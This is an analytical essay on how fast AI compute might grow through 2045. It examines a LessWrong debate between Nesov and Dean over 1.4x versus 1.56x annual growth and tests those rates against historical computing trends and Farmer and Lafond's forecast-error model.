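# How fast AI compute can grow over the next two to three decades, and whether 1.5x a year is too optimistic

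## The 1.56x estimate and how it was reached

AI compute is the processing power that companies use to train AI systems and run them for users. Most of it is in large data centres full of specialised chips. It has multiplied every year since the early 2020s because companies buy more chips each year and each generation of chip does more calculations than the last. Budgets and factories can't grow fast enough to sustain that pace for decades, so forecasters have to choose a slower rate for projections to 2040 or 2050 and justify it.

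The 1.56x estimate comes from a discussion on the online forum LessWrong. In a post on 1 May 2025, *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov argued that the compute of the largest training systems would grow only 1.4x a year once spending on them stopped rising. A commenter who posts as romeo broke the problem down differently, got 1.56x, and asked whether this was realistic over two to three decades "or am I being too bullish?" Nesov revised his own figure upwards, and the two settled on about 1.55x as roughly plausible for 2028 to 2045.

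The commenter is Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He writes on the forum as one of the people behind *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very fast AI progress. The growth rates in his comment come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which he had published a month earlier as a supplement to that scenario.

### Units, and how an AI chip is made

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A training run's compute is the total number of FLOP it performs, which equals the chips' combined rated speed multiplied by the running time and by the fraction of that speed the software uses. Speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers. Because chips differ,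 forecasters often convert amounts of compute into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, does this by comparing each chip's rated 8-bit speed with the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second.

Different measures of hardware can improve at different rates. Compute per area is FLOP/s per square millimetre of chip, price-performance is FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar, and energy efficiency is operations per joule. If a new chip has twice the compute per area but each square millimetre costs twice as much, price-performance stays the same. A growth factor is the number a quantity is multiplied by each year, so 1.56x means 56% annual growth. The stock of compute is everything in service, and the flow is what factories add in a year.

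A chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory (a "fab") prints circuits layer by layer. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light from machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC of Taiwan processes most leading-edge wafers, which are made with the most advanced methods in volume use. The wafer is then cut into chips. An AI processor consumes data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers set stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it and join the two into one densely connected unit, a step known as advanced packaging. The finished units go into racks, and the racks go into a data centre that supplies power, cooling and networking. Any of these stages can hold up the rest. Dean expected packaging and memory to set the limit through 2027 and wafers after that. Expansion is also slow. Epoch AI's *Compute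 scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant fab upgrade takes about two years.

### Nesov's calculation

Nesov started from the machines that trained, or would soon train, the largest models. His speed figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, and his costs cover the whole installation.

| Year | System | Chips | FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 | about 24,000 A100 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | no figure |
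| 2024 | Grok 3, GPT-4.5 | about 100,000 H100 | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5bn |
| 2026 | OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28bn |
| 2028 | extrapolation | no figure | 1.5 × 10²² | $140bn |

Compute rises about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55x a year. Cost rises 2.35x a year between the 2024 and 2026 systems. To estimate price-performance, he compared an H100 at about $45,000 with a Blackwell unit that costs about $55,000 and is 2.5 times as fast. This gives an improvement of 1.42x a year, close to the 1.39x long-run trend he took from Epoch AI.

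Multiplying 2.35 by 1.42 gives 3.3, which doesn't exactly match compute growth over the whole period because the cost figures cover only the second half. Compute grew 3.3x a year in that half, down from 3.7x in the first.

At 2.35x a year, a training system costs $140bn in 2028, which Nesov called borderline plausible, and $770bn in 2030, which he thought impossible unless AI had become far more capable by then. In the replies he explained that the size of the market limits spending. A product that is mildly useful to everyone in the world earns today's technology giants something like $100bn a year, and an AI company with such a product cannot fund trillion-dollar construction. He could picture one company spending $200bn every two years on 5 gigawatts of data centres, including $140bn for computing hardware.

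If spending stops growing there, only price-performance keeps improving. From 2022 to 2028 the largest system would have become about 2,000 times faster. With price-performance improving 1.4x a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take ln 2,000 / ln 1.4, or 22.6 years, until around 2050.

These figures describe a system's speed. The compute used to train a model can grow somewhat faster if training runs get longer. Nesov assumed runs of three and a half months but expected companies to train for longer once new hardware arrived more slowly.

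### Dean's version, from the supply side

Dean was wary of a calculation in dollars because prices contain things like Nvidia's profit margin. He proposed counting silicon:

training compute = compute per area × chip production × share of chips used in the run × training time

For the three years after 2025, romeo put the first three factors at 1.35x, 1.65x and 1.5x. Their product is about 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's 3.55x.

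Two of the three factors include one-off gains. AI chips used only 5 to 10% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity, so their production could grow on existing lines as fast as packaging and memory allowed. Once AI chips have taken up that capacity, making more of them requires more fabs, and Dean expected production growth to fall to between 1.2x and 1.4x, with a median guess of 1.3x. The share of the world's chips used in a single training run can't rise forever either, so its long-run factor is 1x. Dean expected growth in the third factor, compute per area, to slow from 1.35x to 1.2x. Multiplying 1.3x by 1.2x gives 1.56x.

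Dean pointed out that his estimate would fall to Nesov's 1.4x only if production grew at the bottom of his range and growth in compute per area also slowed to 1.16x. He would not bet on improvement that slow, but he thought it "very plausible" that his own numbers were too high. He said production and compute per area could easily grow 1.2x a year each, which makes 1.44x combined. He also suspected that 1.3x for production might be too high after 2035. Dean had used a lower figure in the previous month's forecast, where wafer limits cut production growth to around 1.25x after 2027.

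Later in the thread he raised his estimate of average growth in compute per area to 1.25x a year through 2045. That would give 1.63x if production grows at 1.3x, or 1.56x again if it grows at the 1.25x in his published forecast.

Nesov had a more basic objection, that you can't predict what one company will spend from the world's supply of chips. The fraction of that supply a single firm buys seemed to him a ratio of two unrelated numbers, at least when it isn't close to 0 or 100%. He is right that the two calculations measure different things. His follows the largest training system, while Dean's 1.3x times 1.2x follows the world's yearly output of compute, and the two grow at the same rate only if the leading company's share holds steady. That share has been rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating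 AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year before, and that the leading companies could run out of room to grow by increasing their share within a few years. Once they do, supply will limit their growth too, and Dean's factor of 1x for the share will be the right one.

### The argument over profit margins

Dean first thought the two methods disagreed because Nesov had held profit margins fixed. If investment stops growing, Nvidia should have to cut its prices, and each dollar would then buy more compute. Dean immediately saw that this could explain only part of the gap, because margins can collapse only once.

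Nesov put the full cost of a large H100 installation at about $49,000 per chip, including roughly $34,000 for the server. Even if 90% of the server's price were profit, removing all of that profit would cut the total by only about 62%. At 1.4x a year, that saves 2.8 of the 22.5 years. If the price cut came early, it would also add to the boom before 2029 and make the later slowdown look sharper.

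Dean defended 1.4x a year for price-performance through 2045 by multiplying 1.25x for compute per area by about 1.1x for the area that a dollar buys. The 1.1x combined a fourfold one-off gain from shrinking margins with manufacturing costs that fall 5% a year. Nesov answered that Nvidia's margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre. On that figure, eliminating the margin would raise compute per dollar by a third rather than fourfold, and Dean's 1.4x would fall to about 1.33x. Nesov allowed that the non-chip parts of a data centre might get cheaper too, which could make up some of the difference.

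Dean and Nesov differ here because they disagree about method. Dean builds his rate from separate components and excludes gains that can't repeat. Nesov distrusts this because he thinks Moore's law (the long, steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip) was largely made of one-off gains, with different people noticing different ones at different times. He starts from the long-run price-performance trend and adjusts from there, and he doubts that anyone can work out the trend from its components so far ahead. Another commenter doubted that the trend is a sound starting point, since chip research also needs money.

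### How the two figures met

Nesov reconciled the estimates by assuming higher spending. The largest construction projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19–26bn in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest cloud companies could afford about $80bn a year, three to four times as much. By analogy, he assumed that the largest AI companies of 2050 could spend three times the $140bn cost of his 2028 system each year. He also assumed that they could put two years of spending into one training system, which would then cost $840bn, six times as much as the 2028 system. These assumptions moved the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to 2045. Achieving that increase in the 17 years from 2028 requires growth of 1.56x a year.

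Dean summed up the agreement in two lines: 1.3x production times 1.2x efficiency, and 1.1x investment times 1.4x price-performance, each giving about 1.55x.

The second line is a little too high. A sixfold rise over 22 years is 1.085x a year, which gives 1.52x when multiplied by 1.4x for price-performance. Part of the sixfold rise is also a one-off gain, because a company can go from one year's spending per system to two years' only once. Without that gain, investment grows 1.05x a year, for a total of 1.47x. Nesov made his revision after seeing Dean's number, so the match is not much of an independent check. It is also unclear whether the industry could expand chip production 1.3x a year on budgets that grow 1.1x.

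### The condition attached

The 1.56x forecast applies only if AI disappoints. Nesov's scenario assumes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (training models on problems whose answers a computer can check) does not succeed at scale, and that no other transformative advance arrives before 2045. He did not particularly expect this outcome but could not rule it out. Dean likewise made his guesses through 2045 conditional on "no AGI" (no AI with broadly human-level abilities).

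Nesov expected growth to be uneven, with bankruptcies and distress in the early 2030s, then investment growing faster than 1.1x from a lower base. An average of 1.56x over 17 years can include several years of much slower growth.

The estimated start of the slow phase has already moved. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the initial training of the largest models will use 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. That is growth of 3.9x a year up to 2028 and 2.2x a year for the next three years, so the slow phase would begin in the 2030s. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, from a scenario project that relies on forthcoming work by Dean's group, expects the slowdown sooner, with growth in world AI compute falling from about 2.2x a year now to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. The forecast measures compute in gigawatts,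 so any gain in computing per watt would add to this growth.

### What the rates compound to

Dean described 1.56x as a "2.8x slowdown" from the current pace, and Nesov described 1.4x as 3.7x slower. Because growth compounds, these figures compare how long each rate takes to reach the same multiple. Dividing the growth factors would instead give 3.55 / 1.56 = 2.3. At 3.55x a year, compute grows by a factor of 2,000 in 6 years. At 1.56x, that takes 17.1 years, which is 2.8 times as long. The ratio is the same for any multiple because it equals the ratio of the logarithms: ln 3.55 / ln 1.56 = 1.267 / 0.445 = 2.85.

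Small differences in the yearly factor become very large over the periods in question.

| Growth factor | Basis | Doubling time | Years to 2,000x | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56x | Dean's medians, 1.3 × 1.2 | 1.6 years | 17 | about 7,300x | about 620,000x |
| 1.44x | Dean's lower pair, 1.2 × 1.2 | 1.9 years | 21 | about 1,470x | about 56,000x |
| 1.4x | Nesov, flat spending | 2.1 years | 23 | about 840x | about 24,000x |
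| 1.25x | a low case | 3.1 years | 34 | about 87x | about 810x |

Dean's two pairs of guesses differ only in production, by 0.1x, and he regarded both as reasonable. That difference leads to a fivefold gap in compute after 20 years and an elevenfold gap after 30. Growing at 1.56x a year rather than 1.25x gives more than 80 times as much compute after 20 years.

### Why the stock lags behind the flow

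Dean's 1.56x is the growth rate of annual chip production, measured in compute. The total stock of compute grows at the same rate only after production has grown at that rate for some time. Dean projected that 60 million H100-equivalents would be produced in 2027 and that the stock would be 100 million at the end of that year. Suppose that production growth then slows immediately to 1.56x a year and that every chip stays in service.

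| Year | New compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60 | 100 | 2.5x |
| 2028 | 94 | 194 | 1.94x |
| 2029 | 146 | 340 | 1.75x |
| 2030 | 228 | 567 | 1.67x |
| 2031 | 355 | 923 | 1.63x |
| 2032 | 554 | 1,477 | 1.60x |

The stock of chips keeps growing faster than annual output for years because most of it dates from a period of fast growth, when each year's output far exceeded what came before. At the end of 2027, the newest year's chips make up 60% of the stock. Under steady growth of 1.56x a year they would make up 36%, and the stock's growth rate falls only as the share approaches that level. Retiring old chips would lower all the totals.

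Epoch AI estimates that something like this already happened in 2025, when the world's stock of AI compute tripled while the amount newly installed grew 2.7x.

The effect can completely hide a slowdown in production. If production in the example leveled off at 60 million a year, the stock would still grow 1.6x in 2028, then 1.38x, 1.27x and 1.21x in the following years. A forecaster who looked only at the stock in 2028 would conclude that the 1.56x estimate was holding up.

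## Eighty years of growth in computing capacity and efficiency

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew 58% a year from 1986 to 2007, about the same rate as Dean's 1.56x. This is the closest precedent for Dean's figure because it covers all the machines in use and not just the fastest. Other records go back to the 1940s or earlier, but they track how cheap, small or energy-efficient computing became rather than how much of it there was.

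### The world's computers from 1986 to 2007

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López multiplied the number of each type of computer in use by its speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), then added up the results. They allowed for older machines being slower. They counted a machine as general-purpose if its user decided what it computed. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (2012) lists personal computers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, game consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators as general-purpose.

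The 58% is growth per head of the world's population. Total capacity grew 61% a year, which multiplied it about 21,000-fold in 21 years. In a follow-up paper, Hilbert (2014) split that growth into increases in the number of devices and in their average speed.

| Year | Capacity (millions of MIPS) | Yearly growth since previous row | From more devices | From faster devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 300 | | | |
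| 1993 | 4,400 | 1.47x | 1.08x | 1.36x |
| 2000 | 290,000 | 1.82x | 1.07x | 1.70x |
| 2007 | 6,400,000 | 1.56x | 1.10x | 1.42x |

Over the whole period, the number of devices grew 1.08x a year and speed per device grew 1.49x. Growth factors multiply, so their contributions are best compared using logarithms. Measured this way, extra devices account for only about a sixth of the growth.

Some of the 1.49x, though, reflects what Dean would call chip production rather than better chips. Pocket calculators held 41% of the world's general-purpose computing capacity in 1986, and personal computers held 86% in 2000. When PCs spread in a world full of calculators, the average speed per device jumps even if neither product has improved. Buyers also spend more and get more silicon.

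Hilbert and López considered their computing estimates less solid than their estimates for storage and communication, because there is no agreed unit of computing performance. They used MIPS because the available statistics did, and they filled gaps by interpolation. But over 21 years, even a large error in the starting total has a limited effect on the annual growth rate. If their 1986 total were too high or too low by a factor of three, the true rate would be 1.69x or 1.53x a year instead of 1.61x. A bigger limitation is that they counted what the machines could do running all the time. By their estimate, people used only 6 to 9% of that capacity.

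Growth also varied a good deal from year to year. The *Science* paper divides each year's capacity by the sum of all earlier years' capacity since 1977, which gives the growth rate when growth is steady. This ratio stayed near 40% until the early 1990s, peaked at 88% in 1998 and then fell to roughly 60%.

The two researchers separately estimated the capacity of chips with a fixed task, such as signal processors in modems, microcontrollers in appliances and graphics processors in PCs. This capacity grew 1.86x a year, and by 2007 graphics processors, the predecessors of today's AI chips, supplied 97% of it. The world's total capacity, counting both groups of chips, grew 1.81x a year.

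That would be a more encouraging precedent for AI but a weaker one, because the sample of fixed-task chips is incomplete and a graphics chip's speed is hard to express in MIPS. Much of the growth also came from a one-time change, as graphics processors grew from almost nothing and overtook microcontrollers, which had supplied 90% of this capacity in 1986.

The count of computers stops in 2007, because Hilbert's later updates cover only storage and telecommunications. Grace (2016), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, roughly estimated that total computing capacity had grown 25% a year or less since then. She based this on the price of computing and on yearly hardware spending of between $300bn and $1,500bn. She rejected an extrapolation of the earlier growth rates because it implied, implausibly, that computing hardware was worth at least 40% of the world's wealth.

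Her range is very wide, and she had to raise its bottom end because it initially came out below the 2007 stock. But even the top of the range implies that growth had fallen from about 1.8x to about 1.25x a year. She called this another puzzle and left it unsolved.

### The cost of a calculation since 1850

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) tracks the price of computing from clerks working by hand to the PCs of 2006. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus linked several together: arithmetic speed for the earliest machines, broader formulas for mainframes, and standard software tests for recent computers. Large errors could build up when chaining tests over a trillion-fold improvement, so he checked the index by having a PC perform billions of simple additions and multiplications. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a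 person, compared with 410 billion according to the chained index.

The trend broke around 1944. Progress before then was slow, and afterwards the amount of computing that a dollar bought rose very quickly for six decades. Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, which convert to these growth factors:

| Period | Computing per inflation-adjusted dollar |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.57x a year |
| 1955–1965 | 1.53x |
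| 1965–1975 | 1.44x |
| 1975–1985 | 1.24x |
| 1985–1995 | 2.10x |
| 1995–2006 | 1.84x |

The average from 1945 to 2006 is 1.6x a year. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an earlier draft of the study, put average growth in computer power from 1940 to 2002 at close to 1.5x a year.

Computing per dollar grew by an average of more than 1.5x a year for 60 years, through several changes of technology. The fast growth began before the integrated circuit. This fits Nesov's view that a long trend can consist of successive one-off gains. But in the middle of this period growth slowed to 1.24x a year for a decade, and Nordhaus could not establish why. Forecasts based on the previous ten years would have been far too optimistic in 1975 and far too pessimistic in 1985.

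Price-performance in this sense can overstate what buyers get. Academic price indexes for personal computers in the 1990s imply improvement of about 1.46x a year, while Nordhaus's figure for 1990 to 2002 is 1.78x. He suggests that part of the gap comes from the parts of a computer that don't do computation. In late 2005 an $809 Dell desktop contained a $218 processor, and the disks, ports, software and case were not getting cheaper nearly as fast.

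This probably helps explain why Nordhaus's figures don't match Hilbert and López's. At the rates Nordhaus found for 1985 to 2006, the world's computing capacity would have almost doubled every year even with flat spending. Hilbert and López found that it grew 1.61x a year, even though people were buying more machines. Nesov avoided this problem by pricing whole installations.

### Transistors, energy and supercomputers

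Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he expected slower growth, and over the long run the number has doubled about every two years, or grown 1.41x a year. Manufacturers' figures give the same rate between Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, which had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, which had 80 billion in 2022.

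Part of that increase came from making chips bigger. The 4004 measured about 12 square millimetres and the H100 measures 814. The number of transistors per square millimetre, which is closer to what Dean's forecast depends on, grew only about 1.29x a year between the two chips. It grew about 1.37x a year from Intel's 80386 in 1985 to its Core 2 Duo in 2006, and about 1.27x a year from then until the H100.

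Performance can rise faster than the number of transistors. According to Nordhaus, computer power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law from 1982 to 2001. Smaller transistors also switched faster, so each one did more work per second.

Energy efficiency improved at a similar speed for even longer. From the first electronic computers of the 1940s until about 2000, the number of calculations a computer could do per kilowatt-hour at full load doubled every 1.57 years, or grew 1.56x a year. This trend is called Koomey's law, after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years, or 1.31x a year. The slower rate compounds to roughly 200x in 20 years, compared with more than 7,000x at the earlier rate.

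The TOP500 list, a third long record, has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by their speed at solving a large set of equations. Nordhaus reports that the top machine's speed grew 1.87x a year from 1993 to 2006, but warns that builders probably tuned their machines to the test. The growth continued until June 2013, when China's Tianhe-2 took first place with 33.9 quadrillion operations per second. From 1993 to 2013, growth averaged 1.94x a year.

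Growth then slowed sharply. El Capitan, the American machine that led the list in November 2024, was 51 times as fast as Tianhe-2, which works out to 1.41x a year. Tianhe-2 was an unusually large jump, so starting from it makes later growth look slower, but starting from Titan, the leader six months earlier, still gives only 1.47x.

Growth has probably slowed since 2013 because the machines' power use has risen slowly. On the list, El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts and Tianhe-2 drew about 18, so power grew less than 5% a year. Nearly all of the gain since 2013 has come from energy efficiency, which improved about 1.35x a year. Before then, buyers had also been building much larger machines.

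However, TOP500 misses much of what happened next. Owners submit their machines voluntarily, and most of the big AI companies' systems never appear on the list. The test also uses 64-bit arithmetic, so it doesn't measure the faster, less precise calculations that AI chips specialise in.

### AI hardware since 2019

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025. They estimate that these systems make up 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They fitted trend lines to the 57 that ranked among the ten fastest when they opened.

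| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 2.5x |
| Number of chips | 1.6x |
| Speed per chip | 1.6x |
| Hardware cost | 1.9x |
| Power | 2.0x |
| Energy efficiency | 1.34x |

Speed per dollar grew about 1.3x a year. On a log scale, 70% of the growth in speed came from higher spending. From 1986 to 2007, by contrast, growth came mainly from machines getting much faster, with people buying only a few more each year. The energy efficiency of these systems has improved only slightly faster than the 1.31x a year of Koomey's law since its slowdown.

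Speed per chip in leading systems grew 1.6x a year, faster than for AI chips generally, which improved 1.38x a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.28x for 32-bit. Pilz and colleagues think this is because leading systems use the best chips available. Companies' machines also grew faster than public ones, at 2.7x a year compared with 1.9x, and industry's share of total capacity rose from 40% to 80%.

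The headline growth rate of 2.5x a year depends heavily on the starting point. In March 2025 the fastest system, xAI's Colossus, was a little over 50 times as fast as Summit, the leader in 2019, which works out at 1.9x a year. Summit and several other machines from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend. Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether these machines remained the largest until 2021 or whether their data had missed others.

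The largest sites have grown faster since then. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. The record for power, in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, has doubled every ten months, or 2.3x a year. According to Epoch AI's running estimates in *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, the largest known site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens before then, growth in the capacity record will slow to a little over 2x a year.

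The amount of new compute that factories produce is more relevant to Dean's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The logarithmic growth rate has therefore halved, and it would have to halve again for growth to slow to 1.56x a year.

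So far, growth has exceeded the roughly 2.2x that comes from multiplying Dean's near-term factors for compute per area and chip production. Sales growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the change is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

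The total stock of AI computing capacity, which lags behind sales, appears to be growing faster. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the world's stock had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, an average that includes the 2023 surge.

Epoch AI also estimates that the average performance bought per inflation-adjusted dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 1.49x a year since 2023. If that rate and the 2.5x rate both describe the period since 2024, spending has grown by about 1.7x a year. But price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending. A trend based on one flat stretch and one jump is weak evidence about the next 20 years.

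Shipments of Google's AI chips, which Broadcom supplies, are just as uneven. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the increase at about 65% in a single quarter of 2026, while the chips' combined compute doubled because buyers received a more powerful model. The same collection shows that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x over a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A forecast in FLOP/s leaves out this kind of gain, because hardware can become more useful for a particular job faster than its FLOP/s rating rises.

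### Which trends lasted, and what bent the others

Put side by side, the long records look like this.

| Measure | Earlier growth | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.41x (1971–2022) | no lasting change |
| Computing per dollar | 1.45x (1945–1980) | 1.90x (1980–2006) |
| Calculations per kilowatt-hour | 1.56x (1940s–2000) | 1.31x (after 2000) |
| Fastest listed supercomputer | 1.94x (1993–2013) | 1.41x (2013–2024) |
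| World computing capacity, including fixed-task chips | 1.81x (1986–2007) | 1.25x or less (2007–2016) |
| Compute of AI chips sold | about 6x (2023) | 2.5x (since 2024) |

All but the AI series kept up their earlier pace for 20 years or more, so growth above 1.5x a year for two decades has precedent in computing. Measures of total quantity that grew that fast for three decades are harder to find.

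Much of the slowdown after 2000 has a common physical cause. For decades engineers could lower a transistor's voltage as they shrank it. Its power use fell in proportion to its area, so a chip could hold more transistors and run them faster without overheating. Around the mid-2000s voltages stopped falling much, because transistors at very low voltages leak too much current when they are off. Transistor counts kept rising, but engineers could no longer raise clock speeds along with them. They used the extra transistors to add parallel processing units, and power became the limit on how many could run at once.

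For several years after gains in energy efficiency slowed, supercomputer builders kept TOP500 performance growing quickly by using more processors and more electricity. Public laboratories scaled up more slowly once their machines reached tens of megawatts. AI companies have since built much bigger systems, once they had a commercial reason to pay for them, which shows that the laboratories were limited by budgets rather than engineering.

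The slowdown in the growth of world computing capacity after 2007 could be due to the stall in clock speeds or to a maturing PC market. Both fit the timing, but Grace's estimate is too rough to separate their effects, and it may also be too low. The fall in AI chip sales growth from 6x is easier to explain, because 2023 was the first year of mass buying and that initial jump couldn't be repeated.

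### Whether the 1986–2007 record applies to AI

Hilbert and López measured a period of very fast progress in chips. It overlaps with the two fastest decades in Nordhaus's series and with the fastest shrinking of transistors, and it includes almost all of the rise in clock speeds. The median machine in Nordhaus's data ran at 8 million cycles a second in the 1980s and 1.8 billion in 2000 to 2006, while an H100 runs at just under 2 billion.

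The 200-fold rise in clock speed averaged about 1.33x a year. Dividing the 1.61x annual growth in world computing capacity by that figure leaves only about 1.2x. Growth without faster clocks would have been higher than this, because engineers would have turned to parallel processing sooner, as they later did for AI. But AI forecasters can't count on another 200-fold increase in clock speed.

The PC industry also had plenty of room to grow. In 1986 pocket calculators still supplied two-fifths of the world's general-purpose capacity, and most households had no computer. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2019) describes a cycle in which sales to new buyers funded better chips, which attracted more buyers. PC sales still grew 9% a year from 2000 to 2010.

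AI has a cycle like this now, but Dean's 1.56x covers the years after 2028, when AI will have much less room to grow by taking over existing chip factories. If the trends Pilz and colleagues measured continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200bn and need 9 gigawatts of power. An industry in that position has far less room to grow than the PC makers had in 1986.

The Hilbert and López record also offers reasonable support for 1.5x a year. Growth averaged 1.47x a year even in the slowest seven years, and 1.56x in the last seven, after the 1990s boom had passed. The number of devices grew only about 10% a year over those last seven years. If AI companies can expand production much faster than that, compute can grow at the same rate with much slower improvement in chips.

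Dean's estimate relies on production growth of 1.3x a year to make up for slower gains in compute per area. He expects compute per area to improve by 1.2x a year, well below the 1.49x a year at which speed per device grew from 1986 to 2007. We can't infer from the number of computers in the world whether factories could sustain that production growth, because that number grew by only 1.08x a year and nobody recorded how much silicon each computer contained.

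## How well past growth rates predict later ones

Nesov extends a long-run trend in price-performance, while Dean starts from recent growth rates and lowers them. Both forecasts depend on how closely future growth resembles past growth. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) measured how wrong such extrapolations have been for dozens of technologies. Applied to a trend of 1.4x a year, its results give a range wide enough to include almost every rate Dean and Nesov discussed.

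### How forecast errors grow

The study treats the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the cost carries on from its new level instead of returning to its old trend line.

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They tested the model by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. Each forecast used only the previous six years of costs and extended up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

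In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used to measure the trend, and K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The term τ comes from future shocks piling up. The term τ²/m comes from measuring the trend imperfectly, a mistake that the forecast then repeats every year.

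Dividing by τ² gives the squared error in the average yearly rate, K² × (1/τ + 1/m). The 1/τ part shrinks over longer forecasts because good and bad years partly cancel. The 1/m part is the same for any forecast length, and only a longer past record can reduce it.

Squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a parameter, θ, for the fraction of one year's shock that carries over into the next year's change. A value of 0.63 reproduced the errors they observed. The formula becomes

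K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

### A 1.4x trend projected 25 years ahead

Suppose price-performance has improved 1.4x a year for 20 years, and a forecaster projects it 25 years ahead. The drift is ln 1.4, or 0.336. The size of the shocks, K, differs between technologies, but Farmer and Lafond found that faster progress is usually more erratic. Their fitted line, K = 0.02 + 0.76 × drift, gives a K of 0.276 here.

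With m = 20, τ = 25 and θ = 0.63, the standard deviation of the forecast is 2.81 in natural logarithms, or a factor of 16.5 in either direction.

| | Average yearly growth | Total after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 1.40x | 4,500x |
| 68% range | 1.25x to 1.57x | 270x to 74,000x |
| 95% range | 1.12x to 1.74x | 18x to 1.1 million x |

The model gives roughly a one-in-six chance that price-performance improves by less than 1.25x a year, and the same chance that it improves by more than 1.57x.

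A longer record has limited value, because future shocks would leave a 95% range of 1.21x to 1.62x even if the forecaster knew the underlying rate exactly. Forty years of data would narrow the range to between 1.16x and 1.69x. The choice of K matters about as much as the length of the record. Transistor costs have been steadier than the fitted line implies, and their K of 0.24 gives a range of 1.16x to 1.70x. Costs of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, have been more erratic, and their K of 0.38 gives 1.03x to 1.90x.

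This range covers only price-performance. If spending also grows at exactly 1.1x a year, as in Nesov's version of the estimate, the 68% range for compute is 1.38x to 1.72x. The agreed 1.56x is near the middle of that range, and Dean's more cautious 1.44x is also inside it.

The test behind these ranges is weaker at long horizons, because only nine of the 53 series were long enough for even one 20-year forecast. Testing a forecast like the one above, which uses 20 yearly changes to predict the next 25 years, takes 46 years of data, and only the series for American milk is that long. There was also some evidence that progress fell short of forecasts made more than 11 years ahead.

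The formula describes costs, so it doesn't cover Dean's 1.3x for chip production either. Farmer and Lafond suspected that production strays from steady exponential growth more than costs do.

### Wright's law

The random-walk model assumes that progress depends on time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed that it depends on experience. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed fraction each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. Cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −w. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates w at 0.85 for transistors, 0.68 for DRAM and 0.38 for solar panels, so each doubling cut costs by 45%, 38% and 23%.

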